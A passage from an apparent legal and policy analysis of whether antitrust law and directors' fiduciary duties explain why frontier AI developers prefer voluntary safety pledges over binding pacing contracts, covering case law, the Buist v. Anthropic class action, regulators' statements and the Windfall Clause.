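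In the version with a shared auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside body and none with the other developers. The outside body runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but he points out that when one developer's model fails a test, the others have to stop work too. In effect, each has still agreed to hold back when a competitor's model turns out to be dangerous.

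Courts have treated similar arrangements as conspiracies. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it with one another, but the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan needed the others and went along with it. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and a shared auditor could easily look like the hub. The auditor would be legally safer if each contract covered only that developer's own models, but this would defeat the purpose of the scheme, which was for one developer's failed test to stop the rest.

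The remaining version is a legal requirement. If a statute required developers to stop whenever a model crossed a stated threshold, they would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. A court order could have a similar effect. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a group of nonprofits is seeking an order under California's laws on unfair business practices that would bar five companies from developing more advanced models. Developers would face antitrust risk again only if they privately agreed to go further than the statute or order required.

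### How a working agreement proves itself

In most cartel cases, the plaintiff has trouble proving that the companies had an agreement. Two petrol stations on the same street may charge the same price because they conspired, or because each can read the other's sign. Plaintiffs have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a meeting shortly before a price rise or a decision that would have made no sense unless rivals did the same.

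Felstead's central argument is that the features that would make a contract to pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) would also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The signed commitment is direct evidence of the agreement. Each notification is a record of one competitor telling another about an unreleased product. Inspection reports show that the companies checked one another's restraint, and a penalty for breaking the promise suggests that they didn't expect one another to hold back without it.

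A cautious lawyer could advise removing these features, but the agreement would then be less likely to hold. Without inspections, cheating takes longer to discover. In the five-developer example, a two-year delay raised the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.375 to 0.61. Without notification, a developer may not know it is supposed to stop.

Contract law's requirement of definite terms adds to the antitrust risk. According to Anthropic's essay, a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A judge would need the same details to decide whether a developer had broken a contract to pause. Writing them down precisely helps the contract meet the requirement, but also makes it easier for a plaintiff to show how the signatories agreed to limit competition.

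### Why a court might not enforce the contract

Developers might accept some antitrust risk if they got a binding contract in return. But they may not get one, because US courts can refuse to enforce a promise that violates the Sherman Act. Two Supreme Court cases show roughly when courts can refuse.

In Kelly v. Kosuga (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay for them, arguing that the sale was part of a scheme to prop up prices by keeping onions off the futures market. The Supreme Court made him pay because he had bought the onions at a fair price and an order to pay for them did not restrain trade, whatever else the parties had agreed. The Court distinguished this order from a judgment that would itself enforce the conduct the Sherman Act forbids.

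The Court reached the opposite result in Kaiser Steel v. Mullins (1982). Kaiser Steel's labour agreement required it to pay into union health and pension funds for coal it bought from producers that had no contract with the union. When the funds sued for the money, Kaiser argued that the clause was illegal under antitrust and labour law. The Court held that Kaiser could raise this defence even though it had signed the agreement, because an order to pay would have carried out the promise that Kaiser said was illegal.

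A pacing contract would be harder to enforce than the onion sale. A developer that asked a court to stop a rival's training run would be asking for an order that limits competition. An agreed payment for breach would face the same objection as Kaiser's payments, since a developer would owe it for competing more than the contract allowed. Arbitration might not help, because the winner may still need a court to make the loser pay, and courts can refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy.

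A court could still enforce other promises in the same deal. An auditor that had tested a model could probably collect its fee, as the onion seller did, because testing is a lawful service with its own price. The court might also strike out the limit on pace and enforce the rest of the contract, such as a duty to report incidents, but the contract would no longer require the developers to slow down.

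In both cases, the party that argued that the agreement was illegal was the one that no longer wanted to keep its promise. A developer that left a pacing agreement early could make the same argument, and its rivals might have no remedy except to stop restraining themselves as well. Their agreement would then be self-enforcing in practice, and any antitrust plaintiff could use the signed document against them.

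### Treble damages and who can sue

Antitrust plaintiffs can recover far more than the victim of an ordinary broken contract. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 statute that supplements the Sherman Act, people injured by a violation can recover three times their loss, known as treble damages, plus their legal fees. Congress wanted to encourage victims to sue and to deter violations that might never be discovered. Section 16 of the act also lets private plaintiffs ask for an injunction, a court order that stops the conduct.

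Suppose four developers have a million subscribers between them, and an illegal agreement reduces the value of each subscription by $2 a month. The loss over a year is $24 million, which is tripled to an award of $72 million. Each company is liable for the full amount, whatever its share of the subscribers. If the plaintiffs collect it all from one defendant, federal antitrust law gives that defendant no right to make the others contribute. A small developer could therefore pay the whole award for a slowdown that mostly affected its rivals' customers.

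The federal government can also bring criminal charges, although prosecutors mostly reserve them for clear violations such as price fixing. If the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both assured the developers that they would not challenge a pacing agreement, that would remove the risk of federal enforcement for now. But the statute would still apply, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. State attorneys general can seek treble damages on behalf of residents and can also use their own states' antitrust laws.

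The Supreme Court dealt with informal official approval in United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940). Oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to stop it from driving down prices, and said federal officials had known about the programme and gone along with it. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for approving such plans and the companies hadn't used it. AI developers who relied on encouragement from the White House would face the same problem.

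Federal assurances may not last long either. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring criminal charges, and private plaintiffs have four years to sue for damages. Officials appointed by the next president, who takes office in January 2029, could therefore review an agreement made in late 2026.

State attorneys general have shown that they will act against AI developers without waiting for the federal government. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. These cases are about harm to users, not antitrust, so they don't show that any state would challenge a safety agreement. The eight states even want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. But a single attorney general with different priorities could bring an antitrust case.

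### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California, without waiting for the companies to sign a contract. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent all paying subscribers of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States.

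The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic bring a single claim under section 1. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and so restrained output and quality (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, and the replies from Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as the acceptance. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

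The plaintiffs also allege behind-the-scenes coordination through a working group of company representatives that had been meeting since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior people at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories were asking the government to back an international push to slow down automated AI development. Antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, and the plaintiffs don't object to such requests, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated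 antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't claim that the companies are lying about safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is the reasoning of Professional Engineers, and it allows the plaintiffs to argue that the companies' motives are irrelevant.

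The plaintiffs use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs present this as proof that he knew the risk. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", which they present as proof of intent. The fuller quotation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* is less damaging, because Altman was talking about giving people confidence in the safety of frontier AI and didn't mention a limit on pace. Still, a company's lawyers may now hesitate before letting an executive ask for a waiver in public.

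One of the plaintiffs' two serious difficulties is showing that the companies agreed to limit anything. Interstate Circuit helps them, since it held that competitors can conspire by accepting an open invitation to join a common plan. But what OpenAI most clearly accepted was embedded evaluators, which don't limit its output, and Musk promised nothing in his three-word post. The plaintiffs therefore need the later statements and the alleged working group to prove an agreement to limit something.

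The plaintiffs also face difficulty in showing a loss. Prices haven't gone up, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that the effect hasn't yet reached the products, because the alleged agreement is so recent and models take months to develop, but they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. To win damages, they would eventually have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, which is hard to prove.

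The case is still at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October. In the latest reported ruling, covered on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), the judge denied the company's bid to separate itself. The ruling doesn't decide whether the companies agreed to anything or whether an agreement would have been illegal. An initial case conference is due on 23 December.

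Buist shows that the companies can be sued over informal coordination, though a lawsuit alone doesn't show that they broke the law. Avoiding a contract doesn't remove the risk, because Section 1 covers unwritten understandings as well as contracts. Most price-fixing cartels are self-enforcing agreements, since their members can't sue one another for charging too little.

If pledges can also lead to antitrust lawsuits, fear of those lawsuits is a reason to avoid coordinating on pace in any form, and doesn't by itself explain why developers would choose a pledge over a contract. The antitrust explanation also depends on a contract being easier to prove than a pledge and giving developers little in return if courts won't enforce it.

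In the example of the five developers, each gains 10 a year from joint restraint. Suppose that losing an antitrust case would cost each of them 48, and that signing a written contract creates a one-in-four chance of losing one each year. The expected cost is then 12 a year, which exceeds the gain, so none of them signs. If an informal understanding cuts the chance to one in ten, the expected cost falls to 4.8, and each developer has a net gain of 5.2.

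But with these numbers, antitrust law both rules out the contract and makes the informal pledge that replaces it harder to sustain. A developer that cheats gets 11.2 in the first year (the usual 16 minus the same legal risk) and nothing afterwards, so the discount factor needed to prevent cheating rises from 0.375 to about 0.54.

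## The view that antitrust law leaves enough room

In the week after Amodei published his essay, several current and former antitrust officials said that AI developers could cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption, or that the request for one was suspicious. If existing law allows a binding safety contract, antitrust law is a weaker explanation for why developers haven't signed one. But not everyone who opposes an exemption thinks a contract to slow down would be legal.

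### Why officials oppose an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), mainly distrusts the companies' motives. On 15 September 2026, he said that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that might put a start-up out of business, and an exemption could then let them stop competing with one another. Ferguson described his view as a personal opinion and didn't say whether a joint slowdown would be legal today. He has since opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

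Some smaller developers share his suspicion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to letting a few "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules. Cohere signed the Paris declaration two months later, so he evidently doesn't object to every joint promise. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

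Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous products directly. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analyses, quotes her as saying there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". On this view, a developer that sells an unsafe model would have to answer to regulators and courts, whatever its rivals do. *İnsanlık namına yavaşlıyormuş gibi yapmak*, a Turkish newspaper column by Gündüz, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, made the related point that any company can slow down without asking permission.

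Sacks is right about the law, but a company that restrains itself alone ends up worse off, as in the example of the five developers. Penalties for unsafe products would reduce that disadvantage, but they work less well when the potential disaster is too large for any company to pay for.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, agrees that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and adds that antitrust law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also suggested that the existing framework can allow safety cooperation. He said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la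 IA*. Three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Business Today reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company, Anthropic and Google didn't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. He had a reason to say so, since the three had already been working together for weeks. He also cited the airline industry as a precedent. Airlines share reports of near misses, but they don't agree on how many flights to run, and an agreement to fly less would limit output.

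### The smog case

Enforcers have seen companies use a public benefit to justify cooperation before. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over equipment to reduce smog. In the 1950s, the carmakers had agreed to share their research on pollution controls and license the resulting patents to one another without royalties. The agreement sounded public-spirited because every company could use the best device, whoever invented it, but it also meant that no carmaker could get ahead of the others by inventing one.

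The government alleged that the companies had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date. In early 1964, it said, they agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license the technology to others.

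The case helps explain why an enforcer might distrust a common AI safety standard. Companies can compete on safety, and an agreement to meet a standard can become an agreement not to exceed it. It is also hard for outsiders to check a claim that something can't be done sooner.

A pacing agreement would have a different purpose, because developers would delay the product until the safety work was ready, while the carmakers allegedly delayed the safety equipment and kept selling cars. But an enforcer would still have to work out which kind of delay was happening, using information that comes mostly from the companies.

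### Joint research and common standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects partial protection from antitrust law. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it worried that fear of lawsuits was discouraging joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss. In the earlier example of a million AI subscribers, this limit would reduce the award from $72 million to $24 million.

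Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a well-drafted safety project could qualify, because the act covers experiments, prototype testing and research exchange. Two developers could therefore sign a contract to test each other's models. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the act's protection as only partial. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the act to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk.

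Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that notification rarely suits AI safety work, because researchers may need to warn a rival quickly, before drawing up a formal contract. This is a good objection to relying on the act for informal cooperation, but it doesn't apply to developers that want a contract. The act gives companies 90 days after signing a written agreement to notify the government, so putting a joint research deal in writing makes them safer.

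OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones. They may also have wanted to protect trade secrets, and that concern would keep them from sharing even if the law clearly allowed it.

Developers could also agree on safety tests through a standard-setting organization. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to common standards. In 2004, Congress extended the act's protections to organizations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part.

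Those companies can face antitrust liability if they use the process against a competitor. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which was rejected by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said plastic conduit was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from antitrust liability.

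A small start-up might make a similar complaint if the three largest AI developers wrote a safety standard that only they could afford to meet. Gündüz argues that whoever writes such a standard can use it against competitors, even if their concern about safety is sincere. Letting other companies and outside experts vote on the standard would reduce that danger, but it wouldn't remove the objection to a standard that capped the size of training runs.

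### Assurances from the government

Lawyers had raised a similar worry about cybersecurity, warning companies not to share information with competitors about threats. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC replied in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". A description of a computer virus contains little information about a company's prices or business plans, so sharing it is unlikely to help competitors collude.

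The same reasoning could cover a warning about a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a report of an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. It doesn't work as well for the size of a training run or the planned release date of a model. A developer that learns its rival's next model will be six months late can slow down too without falling behind, even if neither has promised anything.

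Woodward said that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. An update would help, but like any federal assurance, it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or states. Courts may still find the agencies' views persuasive, according to Mondaq's article. After the 2014 statement, Congress still found it necessary to pass the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the sharing of certain cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead thinks some AI safety research might fit the Act's wording, but he doesn't recommend relying on that.

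Developers with a specific contract in mind can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the Antitrust Division says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The division relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. On 5 August, it withdrew a letter it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) uses the two events together to illustrate the value and limits of such guidance.

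A letter still offers valuable protection against prosecution. According to its rules, the division has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had said it didn't intend to challenge, as long as the company had fully disclosed that conduct in its request. Just Security points out that a review often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. The delay matters less for a contract meant to last several years.

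Publicity could be a bigger problem for a pacing agreement. The division normally publishes requests along with its replies, and a public description of a planned slowdown would help plaintiffs like those in Buist, who had to rely on executives' statements. Developers may also fear that the division will say no. Still, if antitrust law were the only thing stopping them from signing a binding contract to test each other's models or share incident reports, a business review would be an obvious step. According to Woodward, no developer had even asked for a meeting by 17 September.

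### The missing guidelines

Developers lost one source of reassurance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

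The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies were unlikely to challenge a collaboration. The main one applied when the participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. A group of leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that limit.

Another safety zone covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. With five frontier developers, a project between two could have qualified because three rivals would remain, but a project involving all five would not have. Neither zone covered agreements that are per se illegal.

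The agencies began work on a replacement on 23 February 2026, when they asked the public for comments. In the Justice Department's announcement, Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The comment period closed on 24 April, and the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They don't appear to have issued a replacement by early December.

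The gap in guidance may have made company lawyers more cautious, but it can't be the main reason for the lack of contracts. The old guidelines were still in force when developers chose voluntary pledges at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts could answer that existing principles are enough, or that the companies need "an exemption or guidance". The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies.

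The experts' reasons differed. One preferred that the government regulate AI in advance, because developers had shown that they don't have the right incentives. Another accepted that legal risk might discourage useful cooperation, but thought that a standard-setting organization could address safety within existing law. A third pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

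Someone can oppose an exemption without believing that joint slowdowns are legal. One expert objected to the idea that existing principles could excuse a loss of competition because it improves safety, arguing that Professional Engineers may rule this out. That expert wanted agency guidance because it is easier to revise than a statute.

The survey is weak evidence of what most antitrust lawyers think. The Chamber chose the panel and selected the seven answers it quotes, without naming the experts who gave them. The survey's second option also combined two very different things, so someone who wanted guidance but no exemption had no clear answer to pick. The experts were also saying what the law should be, and a judge might rule differently on a signed contract.

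### EU law

EU law gives companies more room to argue that an agreement benefits the public. Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union exempts an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions: it must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; include only indispensable restrictions; and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. In 1999, the European Commission used this provision to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, partly because it would benefit the environment. Developers could try to defend a pacing agreement in a similar way, but they would struggle to meet the last condition if every leading developer signed. The Commission has also punished agreements that hold back safer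 or cleaner technology. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An exemption in Europe also wouldn't protect developers from lawsuits in the United States.

### Sharing safety information and agreeing on pace

Much of the disagreement disappears once the type of contract is clear. If two developers agree to report dangerous incidents to each other, each can still release any model whenever it likes, and both can fix problems sooner. Kanter, Woodward and Lehane were mostly defending this kind of cooperation. Felstead and the plaintiffs in Buist worry about agreements to delay models, in which each developer gives up some freedom to compete. Miller also argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, and that existing routes offer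 different degrees of protection.

In practice, uncertainty about the law may discourage companies from even sharing information. Just Security's main example is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. American developers say Chinese companies have used it to copy their models on an industrial scale. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

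But legal fears evidently didn't stop all cooperation on the problem. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the same three companies were working together against copying by Chinese companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Just Security also accepts that competition and personal rivalries may limit how much the companies are willing to cooperate. A company that doesn't want to share information can use antitrust law as an excuse.

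A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced with two House members in July 2026 would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays. It covers listed security risks, such as help with biological weapons and a loss of human control over AI. Companies that share information would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Companies that coordinate a delay would also have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, and the department could still ask a court to stop them. If the bill became law, a developer would find it harder to escape a qualifying pacing contract by arguing that it was illegal.

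Without such a law, antitrust risk is a good explanation of why developers haven't signed a contract to limit their pace. It is a much weaker explanation of why they haven't made a binding promise to share incident reports or hire outside auditors. A developer could even promise audits in a contract with a customer or investor, without involving a competitor.

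## The view that directors' duties discourage binding safety contracts

Even a safety contract that raises no antitrust problem needs the support of a company's directors, who have fiduciary duties. Holland & Knight lists these duties among the risks of joining a pacing agreement. One worry is that directors who give up profitable models to protect the public are giving away shareholders' money. Another is that a long contract restricts later directors, who may know much more about AI and its dangers.

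Delaware law matters most here, because it governs the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Delaware directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders.

### Giving up profit to protect outsiders

Delaware courts start from the premise that directors must maximize the corporation's long-term value, as Business Law Today's *The Nature of Fiduciary Duties Owed to Limited Life Corporations* (2023) explains. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist adopted a defensive measure to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from buying more shares. They said they wanted to protect a culture that put users ahead of profit. The court struck the measure down because the two men had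 chosen to run a for-profit corporation and so couldn't defend a policy that was openly not meant to make it more valuable.

A Meta shareholder later argued in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that Meta's directors should consider the harm its business does to the rest of the economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The same argument would have supported AI safety, since an AI disaster would damage a diversified investor's other holdings too. Laster (2024), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit because Delaware's default rule is that directors look after the value of their own company. A company can adopt a different rule in its charter.

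But directors don't have to take every profitable opportunity. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no personal stake in the outcome. In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the team was losing money because its president refused to install lights for night games. The president allegedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, reasoning that a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team. In *AI in the Boardroom*, a guide for directors, the law firm Fenwick expects the rule to protect most strategic decisions about AI.

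A board could easily give business reasons for signing a safety contract. The contract might prevent lawsuits, reassure large customers or help the company keep researchers who care about safety. In the example of the five developers, joint restraint leaves each company better off by 10, while a company that restrains itself alone loses 6. Directors can therefore defend an exchange of promises more easily than a one-sided pledge that costs the same. This counts against the view that directors' duties explain why developers prefer pledges.

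Directors also face little risk of paying damages for an honest mistake. Delaware corporations routinely include a charter clause that protects directors from personal liability for breaching the duty of care, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). The clause doesn't cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, which include knowingly causing the company to break the law. Doubts about whether a pacing contract violates antitrust law therefore also raise doubts about whether signing it would breach a director's fiduciary duty. A director who believed the contract was illegal couldn't sign it, even if it would benefit the company. Advice from competent lawyers that it was probably legal would help the director a great deal.

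The duty of loyalty also gives directors reasons to take safety seriously. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), shareholders sued the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The company had no board-level system for monitoring food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Model safety is probably as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But to hold directors liable, shareholders must show bad faith, such as a sustained failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of warnings (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A board can meet this duty with internal controls and regular reports, without promising anything to a rival developer.

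### The Windfall Clause

The closest study of whether directors may sign a binding promise of this kind is about sharing profits rather than safety. Cullen O'Keefe recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea that AI companies should promise in advance to share any enormous profits, but had done little with it because of legal uncertainty, mainly about fiduciary duties. Doubts about directors' duties can evidently hold back a proposal before any court has considered it.

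O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, concluded that US law would allow the promise. A developer would sign a contract with an organization that distributes money for the public good, and would owe it nothing significant unless its profits reached a substantial share of the world's economic output. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed a scale like that of an income tax:

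| Part of the year's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of about $488 billion.

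No board could present that as an ordinary donation, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They suppose that a developer in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise would have cost $649 million in 2019. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away about $414 million that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars). The comparison overstates the promise's relative cost, because it sets all the developer's future payments against a single year of Gilead's giving.

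O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, though investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The grant looks absurd in hindsight but was reasonable at the time. The analogy is imperfect because a company that grants options gets an executive's work in return, while a donor gets only goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the goodwill of employees, customers and governments could be worth a lot. They also admit that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

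The same reasoning covers some safety contracts but not others. Suppose that holding back a model for six months would cost a developer $2 billion. A promise to do so only if the model fails a safety test, which the developer expects to happen 5% of the time, would cost an average of $100 million per model. A promise to hold back every model for six months would cost the full $2 billion each time, so the developer's directors would need to point to a much larger benefit, such as matching restraint by rivals.

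The argument also gets weaker as the triggering event becomes more likely. If the developer in the Windfall Clause example had a 10% chance of success instead of 1%, the expected cost of its promise would be $6.5 billion. Similarly, a board that expects its next model to be dangerous can't claim that a promise to hold back dangerous models would cost the company little.

### Contracts that tie the board's hands

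A contract can be a good bargain and still take too much control away from the board. The best-known example is Paramount v. QVC (1994). Paramount, the film company, had agreed to merge with Viacom. In their contract, Paramount accepted restrictions on its talks with other bidders and promised Viacom $100 million and an option on Paramount shares if the deal fell through. QVC then made an offer that appeared to be worth over $1 billion more. Paramount's directors said the contract limited their freedom to deal with QVC.

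The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a contract term is invalid if it requires directors to act in a way that limits the exercise of their fiduciary duties. Read broadly, this rule would threaten almost any long-term contract, because directors may later find a better deal. But Paramount's board was selling control of the company, and courts examine such decisions more closely because shareholders can usually sell control only once.

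A safety contract wouldn't normally involve the sale of the company, but it might need a clause about one, because a developer could otherwise escape a limit on its models by selling them to a company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues considered the same escape from the Windfall Clause and found that it wouldn't be profitable, because the sale price would count as profit. A limit on pace has no such protection. A clause that let the developer sell only to buyers who accepted the limit would solve the problem, but it might also exclude the highest bidder and so conflict with QVC.

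The Moelis litigation concerns limits on a board's everyday decisions. In 2014, a day before shares in the investment bank Moelis & Company began trading, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. It required the board to get his written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action, which covered nearly everything a board does. A pension fund challenged the agreement under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which puts the board in charge of the business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

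The bank argued that all contracts limit a board. An exclusive supply contract stops it from choosing another supplier, and a loan may stop it from paying dividends. The bank said that if the founder's agreement was invalid, these contracts were too. Laster (2024) disagreed in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Section 141(a) applies only to contracts that are part of a company's internal governance, meaning the allocation of power among its directors, officers and shareholders. For those contracts, a court asks whether they substantially prevent directors from using their own best judgment. The founder's consent rights did, so they failed the test.

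The legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18) in 2024. According to Willkie's *2024 Delaware Year End Review* (2025), the section lets a corporation make this sort of agreement with current or prospective shareholders for whatever minimum consideration the board sets. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2026 because the pension fund had sued nearly ten years after the signing. The court didn't decide whether the founder's rights were valid.

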